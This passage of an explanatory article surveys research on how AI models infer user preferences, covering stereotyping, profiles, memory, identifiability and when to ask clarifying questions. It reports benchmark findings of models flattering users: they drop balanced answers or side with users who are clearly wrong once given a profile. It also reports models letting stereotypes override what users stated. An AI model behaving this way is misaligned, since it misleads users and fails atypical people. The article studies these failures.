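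Swapped labels are a cleaner test than unusual preferences, but they test something different. "Negative" has a settled meaning, so a model that ignores the swap may be treating it as a mistake, much as an assistant should when a user has a fact wrong. A preference for long flights, by contrast, is merely uncommon. The large models' success shows that context can override a very strong expectation when every example is consistent and bears on the same question, but not that these models would notice a preference from evidence scattered across a year of emails. Establishing that would require results on preferences. In the flight game, recommendations become less accurate the further a user's preferences are from the model's prior.

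### When a stereotype displaces what the user said

Facts that users state outright should be the easiest for an assistant to handle. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tests whether models hold on to what users say about their own age, gender, race or social class. In 14,000 conversations built from templates, a simulated user opens either by naming a group ("I am a 16-year-old") or with a greeting that doesn't reveal one. Six rounds of ordinary questions follow, about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing by friends. The topics are neutral in some conversations and fit a stereotype in others. Sometimes the stereotype conflicts with the group the user named. For example, a user might say he is a man and then ask about clothing design.

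Neplenbroek and colleagues ran the conversations on three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Asking a model "What is my gender?" revealed little, because the models often declined to answer. So they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and trained probes to read the user's group from the model's internal activity. They also measured surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to a possible next word, and took the group with the lowest surprisal as the model's best guess.

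When the topics were neutral, the models mostly retained what users had said about themselves, although the accuracy of OLMo's probe for age had fallen to 67% by the end. When users had said nothing about their identity, the models relied on stereotypes. Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases after conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. When asked to write about the user attending a festival of their own culture, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop.

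Stating an identity reduced this effect but didn't remove it. Gemma did worst. For users who had said they were white or non-binary, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe picked the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated one in 24% to 39%. Llama kept most stated identities but got the gender wrong in up to 38.6% of cases. The effect on the models' answers was smaller. Only Gemma's answers consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

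Neplenbroek and colleagues also used the probes to correct the model. For each group, a probe contains a direction in the model's internal activity. They multiplied the direction for the stated group by a chosen strength and added it to the activity at several layers while the model was answering. By the end of the conversation, the model's best guess was the stated group in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. When the strength was too high, the answers contained only the name of the group.

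The same method failed for users who had said nothing about themselves. Steering the model towards "no information" left its direct answers unchanged and made its stories and recommendations mention the stereotyped group more often. Steering can apparently restore a fact the user supplied, but not stop the model from guessing one the user left out.

### Profiles that flatten individuals

Some products supply such facts themselves by giving the model a short profile of the user. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how a demographic profile affects a model's predictions about an individual. Seven models predicted how each of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, would answer 55 questions. The profile contained details such as age, education and occupation.

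For five of the seven models, the profile made the predictions more accurate. The correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and the person's own rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But the predictions also moved towards the average of the person's group. For 80.8% of respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the respondent's own answers were. The figure was 83.2% for Qwen2.5-72B and 79.8% for DeepSeek-V3. It was about 50% when Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's answers with those of another randomly chosen member of the group.

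Much of what Zhong and colleagues call stereotyping is unavoidable. A profile doesn't show how one 45-year-old teacher differs from another, and without data on the individual, shrinkage gives exactly the group average. A model that always answered with that average would score close to 100% on their measure and might still be the best predictor available. Qwen2.5-7B's stereotyping is harder to justify, because the profile made its predictions worse, lowering the correlation from 0.599 to 0.550, yet its answers were closer to the group's in 69.4% of cases.

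Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments. The share of people whom GPT-5.1 pulled towards the group fell to 32.4%, and the average across all seven models fell from 66.2% to 43.8%. They conclude that conversation preserves individuality better than labels do, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. With the conversations, GPT-5.1's correlation dropped to 0.539 and 0.574, below its level with no information about the person. Its answers had moved away from the group without getting closer to the individual. GPT-5 had written the users' side of these conversations from the same survey profiles, so they may have contained little evidence about the individual. In a check on 80 real conversations, three of four models again moved away from the group average, but the check didn't measure whether they moved closer to the person.

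*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in eight models that listen to speech, including Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral. Telling a model the speaker's age or gender in writing made it better at tailoring an answer when the speaker had asked for that, but also strengthened stereotyped responses when the speaker had not. Much of the stereotyping remained when the models read a transcript, which suggests that it came from the underlying language model rather than the voice.

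Models make fewer unsupported inferences about users who defy a stereotype than about users who fit one, but they still make many. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had 12 models infer the traits of 150 simulated users and counted the inferences that went beyond the evidence. The rate was 44.8% for users who fit a stereotype and 37.0% for those who defied one. Every model showed this difference, from 4 percentage points in GPT-5.4-nano to 10.5 in Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the unsupported inferences about users who defied stereotypes were made up.

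### Too much weight on the user

Models can also apply what they know about a user where it doesn't belong. *BenchPreS* (2026) stored users' preferences in a model's memory and then asked for formal documents addressed to other people. The models wrote about somebody's rental history from a comedian's perspective, formatted a document in a legal dispute as a school newsletter, and put emojis in financial advice.

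Gemini 3 Pro applied stored preferences in 88.7% of the cases where they were appropriate and 86.5% of the cases where they were not. A prompt designed to reduce inappropriate use cut it to 12.8%, while appropriate use fell only to 84.9%, so the model could evidently distinguish the two kinds of case but didn't do so by default. Step-by-step reasoning didn't have the same effect. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B used preferences more often than the ordinary version, both when they were appropriate and when they weren't.

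*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* attributes the problem mainly to language models' general tendency to reuse and extend whatever is in their context. In its example, the memory records that a user likes a lively home full of guests. When the user wants to buy something for a moody cat, the model's answer mentions the guests.

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured three costs of personalisation in 13 models. The first is irrelevant personalisation, where a model brings the user's job or health into an unrelated question. The second is narrowing, where a model leaves out options that the user would find useful. To measure it, they pooled the options that models had suggested to 50 users for 100 requests for advice, marked which ones would be useful to each user, and checked how many of those the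 model offered. The third is sycophancy, where a model drops a balanced answer for one that suits the user's opinions, or sides with a user who is clearly in the wrong.

The table gives some of their results with and without a user profile. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better. For leaving out personal details, the table shows only the score with a profile, because a model without one has no details to bring up and scores about 100.

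| Model | Leaving out irrelevant details, with profile | Useful options offered, without → with profile | Resisting sycophancy, without → with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 87.4 → 34.2 | 76.2 → 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.3 | 86.5 → 46.9 | 99.5 → 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5 | 86.2 → 40.1 | 49.0 → 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 55.1 → 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0 | 77.8 → 50.4 | 100 → 46.5 |

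Language models did the scoring, and human checkers agreed with them 84% to 90% of the time. Personalisation is meant to narrow the options to some extent, but the scoring models had marked the missing options here as useful to that particular user. Which options went missing also depended on attributes such as gender, age and physical health. A profile can therefore lead a model to suggest what people of the user's age or gender are expected to want, even though it appears to be attending closely to the user.

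The sycophancy scores need more careful interpretation. When Wang and colleagues reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers they checked switched to the opposite side. Switching would be correct behaviour for a matter of taste, such as long or short flights, but it is a fault when the user has asked for a neutral assessment or has a fact wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they count as risks, such as adapting the tone to a user's mood, may be welcome in other settings.

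How a model receives information about a user greatly affects how it uses that information. Wang and colleagues also tested a system that looked up past conversations only when the question seemed to call for it. With this system and no profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.3 for leaving out irrelevant details, compared with 26.5 when the profile was always present. The lookups did less to prevent the other two problems. The same model offered 46.4% of the useful options, only slightly more than with the profile.

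As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had both a profile and past conversations, this raised its score for leaving out irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0, but the share of useful options it offered rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. Users are also less likely to catch missing options themselves, because they can see an odd remark about their job and tell the assistant to stop, but have no way of noticing an option it never showed them.

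## Telling a real preference from a slip, an oversight or a missing fact

Counting the traveller's long flights shows how consistently they choose them, but not why. The first booking has at least seven possible explanations. The traveller may like long flights, or may have tapped the wrong flight. They may have compared departure times and seats without looking at the duration. Their employer may require an airline that flies only the longer route. They may have wanted to see a friend in the connecting city that week, or may have booked the seat for a colleague. Or they may have wrongly believed that the shorter flight lands two hours out of town.

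These explanations differ in what they predict the traveller would do next. The table assumes that, apart from the explanation in question, the traveller prefers short flights.

| Explanation | Reads the confirmation | Looks at the durations | Learns where each flight lands | Makes the same work trip again | Takes a holiday there alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real preference | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it | long | long |
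| Slip | switches | switches | switches | short | short |
| Inattention to duration | keeps it | switches | keeps it | either | either |
| Employer's rule | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it | long | short |
| Friend in the connecting city | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it | short | short |
| Booking for a colleague | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it | short | short |
| False belief about the airport | keeps it | keeps it | switches | long | long |

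Where two rows differ in a column, the column heading describes a test that separates those two explanations. The rows for the friend and the colleague are identical, but the passenger's name on the ticket distinguishes them. Real people don't always fit the table, since some never read confirmations. An assistant can run the first three tests by showing the user a sentence, but the last two require waiting for another trip, and the holiday may never happen.

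### When more of the same evidence doesn't help

Suppose that 5% of travellers like long flights and another 5% take them because of an employer's rule. Both groups pick the long flight 90% of the time, and the other 90% of travellers pick it 10% of the time. After a traveller picks one long flight, there is a 25% probability that they like long flights and a 25% probability that they are following the rule. After two long flights, each probability is 45%, and after three it is about 49%. More long flights would bring each probability closer to 50% but never above it, because every choice multiplies both by the same number.

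If the designer had initially guessed that the rule was twice as likely as the preference, it would stay twice as likely no matter how much evidence the assistant saw. An assistant that had never considered the rule would do even worse, because three long flights would make it 97.5% sure of a preference the user might not have.

The long flight is the right booking for the next work trip whether the traveller prefers it or is following a rule. The difference matters when they plan a holiday, because the rule no longer applies. The assistant learns more from that one booking than from any number of further work trips. If the traveller chooses the long flight, the probability of a real preference rises from 49% to 90%, and if they choose the short one, the probability of the rule rises to 88%.

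### What behaviour alone can't settle

The traveller's work trips illustrate a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether any amount of a given kind of data could single out the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem affects every attempt to infer preferences from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then even an observer who knows π perfectly has one equation with two unknowns:

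p(R) = π

Different combinations of preferences and ways of choosing, including many absurd ones, could explain why a traveller keeps booking long flights. The traveller might like long flights and choose well, hate them and make the worst possible choice every time, or care about nothing and book them by reflex.

When several explanations fit a person's choices, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann treated each explanation as a pair, made up of what the person wants and how they make choices, and measured its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They proved that absurd pairs are among the simplest, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argued, but did not prove, that a realistic pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects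 each decision. Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic pair from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as choosing reasonably, which observation can't supply. The noisily rational model is one such assumption, and it rules out the traveller who always books what they hate. Designers can therefore still build a useful assistant despite the theorem, but their idea of a mistake has most effect on atypical users. If a designer assumes that everybody wants short flights and that some people choose badly, the assistant will treat each long flight as further evidence that this traveller chooses badly.

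A choice can also be hard to interpret when we don't know what the person believes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money and think her hand is better, or want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is better. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help show which, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this comparison also relies on assumptions about people.

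Most replies add assumptions or bring in another kind of evidence. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where researchers already know the reward, so that a system can learn how people's actions, including their mistakes, relate to their aims. This should work well for a new user who makes the same sorts of mistakes as the people in the training data. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, which show how a person trades one kind of error against another. For example, a traveller who books a tight connection shows how they weigh a missed flight against a long wait. Under the paper's assumptions, such decisions can identify the exact trade-off even when the person doesn't decide optimally, and greater uncertainty makes this easier.

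Changing the circumstances is another way to get new evidence. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that scoring each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions in a new environment. Experiments that vary the environment may identify the true reward. Some predictions are safe without these experiments because every reward function that fits the data gives the same prediction, as with the traveller's next work trip. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reaches a similar result for biased users. A biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another, so a system that only observes behaviour can't distinguish them.

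The simplest information to add to a choice is the reason for it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, imagine a robot learning to fetch a box big enough for toys. In every comparison the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one, so the robot can't tell whether size or colour matters. If the person adds that they chose the box because it was large, the training method attributes the choice to the part of the robot's representation that matches this reason. When the test conditions changed, rewards learned with reasons were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those learned by competing methods. A traveller who mentions "company policy" helps the assistant in the same way.

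### False beliefs and temptation

Designers can also build particular human failings into the model of how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. In its model, the value of an outcome d steps away is multiplied by 1 / (1 + k × d), where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts the future this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take the $100 on day 30.

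Evans and colleagues simulated a person walking through a small town to find lunch. One kind of person sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop. A program infers the person's preferences, beliefs and impatience together from the route. In one test, the person ate donuts on two days out of three and took the detour to the cafe on the other. The program still assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the cafe. A version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and could account for the detour only as noise.

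The same detour can have different explanations depending on what the person believed. If the noodle shop along the way was closed and the person didn't know, they may have been heading for noodles and settled for the cafe. Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the routes without telling them what the walker knew or usually liked. People cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation.

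An assistant with this kind of model could too easily explain away a real love of donuts. The detour is persuasive because the walker took a longer route to avoid the shop. Without similar evidence, two donut lunches out of three are better evidence of liking donuts. Evans and colleagues checked their program against the judgements of 50 people, of whom 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Other people's judgements are also a doubtful standard for an atypical user, since they come from general expectations, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives.

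### When no available preference fits

Choosing among explanations works only if the right one is among them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a robot to detect when the right one is missing. The robot infers the person's preferences together with a rationality parameter, β, which is high for a preference that makes the person's behaviour look purposeful. If β is low for every preference the robot can represent, none of them explains the behaviour well.

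If a designer allows only negative or zero weights on flight duration, the assistant cannot represent a preference for long flights. When a traveller chooses the longer of two flights twenty times in a row, the assistant's best explanation is that they pick at random, though random picks would produce that record only about once in a million times. This mismatch would expose the designer's mistake, because a user whose choices are consistent but look random to the model probably has a preference that the model lacks.

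Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot could represent preferences about efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When 12 people demonstrated how to avoid the laptop, 10 of the demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right preference. When people steered the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the robot could not represent, it had low confidence in every preference it could.

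In a further study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it as it moved. When a correction concerned a feature that the robot couldn't represent, a robot that took every push at face value changed things the person hadn't meant to change. The robot that estimated β came closer to the behaviour people wanted, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. The two robots did about equally well on features that both could represent.

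The method fails when a wrong explanation fits the behavior. From a different starting position, some of the paths people used to keep the robot away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. Bobu and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely the more preferences a robot can represent, because one of them will usually fit. Language models can describe almost any preference, so they are presumably more prone to this error than a robot with three features.

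Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't explain a correction could stop and ask, or discard the correction and carry on. Discarding it is sensible if the person slipped. But inexplicable corrections will often come from people whose preferences the designer didn't foresee, and discarding their corrections overrides those preferences.

### Finding the feature that a person neglected

Inattention needs a different test, because somebody who forgot about duration and somebody who doesn't care about it will both book flights of all lengths. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for this problem, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ). People guide the arm of the researchers' robot to teach it to carry a mug across a cluttered table. Somebody concentrating on keeping the mug upright may move it past a laptop at varying distances, even though they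 would hate to spill coffee on the laptop.

ASQ gives each feature its own rationality value:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ), summing over all the features i

Here φᵢ measures feature i in the demonstration, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably they attended to it. If either βᵢ or θᵢ is zero, the feature has no effect on the demonstration, so the robot can't tell whether the person overlooked the feature or didn't care about it.

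ASQ first uses a language model, GPT-5.2 in the experiments, to read a description of the task and judge which features matter, so that the robot doesn't ask people about irrelevant details such as a fork. It then measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. People tend to hold a feature steady when they are paying attention to it, so wide variation suggests neglect. To find out how much variation to expect, Merker and colleagues simulated people who did and didn't pay attention to each feature. ASQ compares the variation in the demonstrations with both simulated cases and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features.

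The robot then names those features using a template sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from all the demonstrations together, it gives distance to the laptop a low β in the old ones and a high β in the new ones. It gives features that the person handled well at first a high β in the old demonstrations and a low β in the new ones.

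In the user study, 12 people taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed what it would currently do, or named the feature it was unsure about. The result improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened by 0.018 when it made no comment and by 0.016 when it gave the preview. On this scale, 1 is the gap between the best and worst available paths.

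Most of this gain came from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues gave every feature the same β, the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the result worse by 0.017. When they used ASQ's separate values for all three ways of asking, the differences were no longer significant. However, using those values means assuming that people attended to the named feature, and the robot has good reason to assume this only if it told them to. Participants didn't report a lower workload when the robot named the feature. Five liked this approach best, five preferred the preview, and two preferred no comment.

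The study didn't test whether ASQ can tell neglect from indifference. Merker and colleagues told all participants to care about the laptop and the other goals, and the robot always named the right feature. If the traveller consistently chose eleven-hour flights, that would at least be evidence against inattention. It wouldn't rule out the employer's rule, which would keep the durations just as consistent.

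### Comparisons in place of demonstrations

ASQ asks for more demonstrations from people who have already struggled to give good ones. In a follow-up published in October, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had people choose between two possible paths for the robot's arm instead. The robot still starts from imperfect demonstrations, but it builds a prior over the person's weights that treats three groups of features differently:

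- For features that the person handled consistently, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For neglected features, it uses a flat prior, so that only the person's answers determine the weights.
- For features that the language model considers irrelevant, it uses a prior concentrated near zero. The model judges each feature ten times, and the more often it answers "irrelevant", the more strongly the prior pulls the weight towards zero.

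The robot picks the comparison that it expects will most reduce its uncertainty. It is most uncertain about the neglected features, so it tends to offer two paths that differ in those features.

Across 20 simulated set-ups, this prior beat the standard method, which takes the flawed demonstrations at face value, by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8% after four questions, came in a set-up where the simulated person had neglected both the robot's distance from a human and whether its sharp utensil pointed at that human.

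A new group of 12 people then tried the old and new priors, each with and without a sentence naming the neglected feature. They answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. The new prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward, and each helped more when the other was present. Explanations also reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, though participants' rankings showed no significant preference for them. The demonstrations were simulated and the robot was told in advance which features they neglected, so the study provides little evidence of how well the robot would diagnose neglect in real people.

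Focusing on one feature can leave it unclear how to weigh that feature against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature. In simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but results later declined because the answers didn't say how to balance that feature against the rest.

### The odd feature that a filter removes

Both methods prompt GPT-5.2 to judge whether "a typical human" would consider a feature necessary, and to answer no if the case is unclear. Most people wouldn't care how close a coffee mug gets to an apple, but someone with a severe apple allergy might care a great deal. ASQ removes the apple from consideration before looking at any demonstrations, so the robot would never ask about it, even if the person carefully steered the mug around it.

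The October version is more forgiving, because it only pulls the weight towards zero and answers can pull it back. But when it adds an explanation, it assumes that people's answers depend only on the features named in that explanation. If the apple isn't one of them, no answer can change the apple's weight. The simulations couldn't show this harm, because every simulated person gave the apple and the other supposedly irrelevant objects a weight of exactly zero.

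ASQ's variance test could reduce the risk. If the mug's distance from the apple is unusually steady across demonstrations, the person may be attending to it, even if a typical person would not. ASQ already treats the variation in each feature as independent, so it could check the discarded features one at a time. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could also name features whose relevance is uncertain and ask whether they matter before requesting demonstrations. This would help an atypical user only if the robot asked about features that the filter would have removed.

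### Preferences that hold in one context

A preference can be real and still apply only in some situations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants to emphasise classical methods in papers with Dr. Chen and computational methods in papers with Dr. Park. An assistant that used the same mix of methods in every paper would suit neither collaboration.

The benchmark contains 756 simulated histories, which human annotators checked. Each has eight earlier conversations in which the user reveals preferences through feedback, followed by a new request. Some histories include a conflicting preference from another context, and others include one that later changed. The model must identify which preference applies to the new request. Precision measures how much of the model's answer matches the user's actual preference, and recall measures how much of that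 preference the answer covers.

Kim and colleagues tested ten models from early 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. When it received only the conversations relevant to the new request, its precision rose to 69.6% and its recall to 84.5%. Finding the relevant conversations was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the model still made mistakes when given only those.

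Most models did better when a preference had changed over time than when two contexts conflicted. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to rely on the latest conversations, which works for a user who has changed their mind but not for one who has different preferences with two collaborators. They also examined 50 poor answers each from DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1 had used a preference from the wrong context in 86% of its poor answers. Half of Llama's ignored the earlier conversations and either repeated something from the request or relied on common sense.

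The models could usually follow a preference when given it. When Kim and colleagues supplied the right preference, the average score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses rose from 7.16 to 9.63 out of 10. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether an assistant can judge when to apply a preference. It pairs cases that have the same request and preference but different situations, so that the assistant should apply the preference in only one of them.

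Summaries of past conversations only partly solve the problem. In *CUPID*, they helped the weaker models considerably, but mostly by letting them find more of the user's preferences. The models didn't get much better at choosing the relevant one. A summary can also leave out the context of a choice. If it doesn't mention that the traveller's long flights were all work trips, the assistant has no reason to suspect, when the traveller books a holiday, that an employer's rule explained the earlier bookings.

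## When the assistant should ask

The traveller could say in one sentence whether an employer's rule explains the long flights. Getting that sentence means interrupting someone who delegated the booking to avoid dealing with it, so the assistant has to judge whether the answer is worth the interruption. The usual measure is the *value of information*, the expected improvement in the outcome from getting an answer before acting. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a formula for it that amounts to this:

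value of a question = expected result of acting after the answer − expected result of acting now

The first term averages over the answers the user might give. In both terms, the assistant takes the best action it can find with what it knows at that point. It should ask when the value of the question exceeds the burden of asking it. Without that burden, asking would never be worse than not asking, because an assistant that handles answers well can always ignore an answer that doesn't help.

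In the traveller example, the assistant starts with a 5% probability that the traveller likes long flights. The traveller's choices match their preference 90% of the time, and a wrong booking is a loss of 1. After the traveller chooses one long flight, the assistant would book a short one and be wrong 32% of the time, so a perfect answer to its question is worth 0.32. After two, it would book a long one and be wrong 19% of the time, so the answer is worth 0.19. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a non-refundable ticket, where a wrong booking is a loss of 10.

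| Long flights chosen | Chance the traveller likes them | Booking without asking | Value of a perfect answer, loss of 1 | Value of a perfect answer, loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | short | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 32% | short | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 81% | long | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 97.5% | long | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 99.7% | long | 0.003 | 0.03 |

If a question makes the traveller worse off by 0.1, the assistant should ask about an ordinary ticket after one or two long flights and otherwise book without asking. For a non-refundable ticket, it should ask from the start and stop after the fourth long flight.

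Real answers are sometimes wrong. Suppose the traveller replies in a hurry and makes a mistake 10% of the time, so that the reply is exactly as informative as one more choice of flight. It is then worth 0.22 after one long flight, 0.09 after two and nothing after three. After three, even the reply "short" would only lower the chance that the traveller likes long flights to 81%, and the assistant would still book the long one. Higher stakes don't make the reply more useful, because they only multiply a value of zero. Before buying an expensive ticket, the assistant needs a more careful answer, which it might get by showing both flights with their durations.

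### Why uncertainty is a poor trigger

A simpler rule is to ask whenever the assistant is unsure. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind for robots. The system looks for pairs of demonstrations in which a person behaved differently and the instruction doesn't explain why, such as steering the robot straight past a shirt on the floor but around a drill. GPT-4 then proposes hidden preferences that could explain the difference and gives each a probability. If one is clearly the most likely, the robot adopts it. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, as measured by their entropy, the robot asks the person.

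The robot inferred a preference for avoiding electronics from the drill, and it later went around a laptop that wasn't in its training. GPT-4's entropy was higher for personal matters, such as favourite food, than for conventional ones, such as keeping away from a hot stove. In a study with 12 people, asking participants for their preferences produced better robot behaviour than relying on GPT-4's best guess.

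But suppose the person avoided the drill because it was a present and they didn't want it scratched. The model would still rate "avoids electronics" as the most likely explanation because it is the conventional one, so the robot would adopt it without asking. Low uncertainty shows only that the model rates one explanation well above the others, and that explanation is more likely to be wrong for an atypical user.

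Value of information has the same weakness, because the assistant calculates it from its own beliefs. If the assistant thinks only 0.1% of travellers like long flights, an answer is worth 0.001 at the start and 0.075 after the user has chosen two long flights. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the assistant won't ask until after the third. Higher stakes make it ask sooner, but they don't help if the preference is missing from its model.

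Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, call such an assistant "confidently wrong" and argue that it needs to learn from corrections after it acts, as well as ask questions beforehand. When a user's preferences change but the requests don't seem ambiguous to the assistant, its expected number of mistakes without corrections grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If it learns from the first correction after each change, it makes at most one mistake per change. The proof assumes that the user corrects the mistake and that the correction reveals the right action.

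Uncertainty also doesn't always affect what the assistant should do. In the example with the employer's rule, after three long work flights, a real preference and the rule were each about 49% likely to be the explanation. Either way, the assistant should choose a long flight for the next work trip, so asking which explanation is right is worth nothing at that point. Before a holiday, the same question is worth 0.49.

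Language models' own uncertainty is also an unreliable signal of when to ask. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models remained highly confident even when they asked for clarification. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found the signal too weak to trigger questions reliably.

A model that recognises a gap in what it knows does not necessarily ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), the Claude models asked more often than the others tested, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that models unsure of a user's preference recognised the right strategy 82.4% of the time when given options, but used it unaided only 36.9% of the time. When told which strategy to use, they followed it in 95% of turns. This suggests making the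 decision to ask a separate step.

### Comparing a question with an action

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add such a step to a language model without training it. Their method is called REVOIR. Take the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could mean the 1947 film or one of its remakes. REVOIR deals with it in four steps:

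1. The model writes five guesses about what the user means and rates how well each fits the conversation. Rescaled to add up to 1, the ratings serve as probabilities.
2. It drafts an answer and scores it against each guess. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. It writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each of the five intentions, revises its probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores that.
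4. It subtracts the cost of reading and writing the messages, and asks the best question only if that beats acting.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, the assistant can also learn by acting. REVOIR therefore adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as the probability that its best guess is wrong, so a best guess with a 70% probability gives a 30% chance of correction.

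Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous questions, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when the user was willing to read 200 words and write 100 per message without penalty. Correctness is scored from 0 to 1, and a model given the right answer scored 0.62. "Reason, then ask or answer" is a standard prompt called ReAct.

| Method | Questions, answer final | Correctness | Questions and corrections, user can correct | Correctness |
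|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Ask for the most information | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| Reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |

The methods differ little in correctness, but REVOIR interrupted the user less once corrections were possible, while every other method that asked questions interrupted more. Asking for the most information gave slightly better answers in that setting but took more than twice as many interruptions.

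More reasoning did not lead to better decisions about asking. With the ReAct prompt, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning efforts above low, and other reasoning models showed a similar trend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that the models use the extra reasoning to improve the answer rather than to decide whether they need to ask.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered without asking a question by listing the Santas from four different versions of the film. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than those of any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring rule didn't penalise length. Listing several answers works for questions about films, but an assistant booking the traveller's flight has to choose one.

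### Learning how somebody likes breakfast

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests a case closer to the traveller's. An assistant has to prepare breakfast in a simulated house described in text. There are eight tasks, such as making an omelette, and a language model plays 16 different users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or wanting drinks served before food, and five or six of them matter in a typical task. The score is the share of relevant preferences that the assistant satisfies, and failing to make the tea counts as violating every preference about tea.

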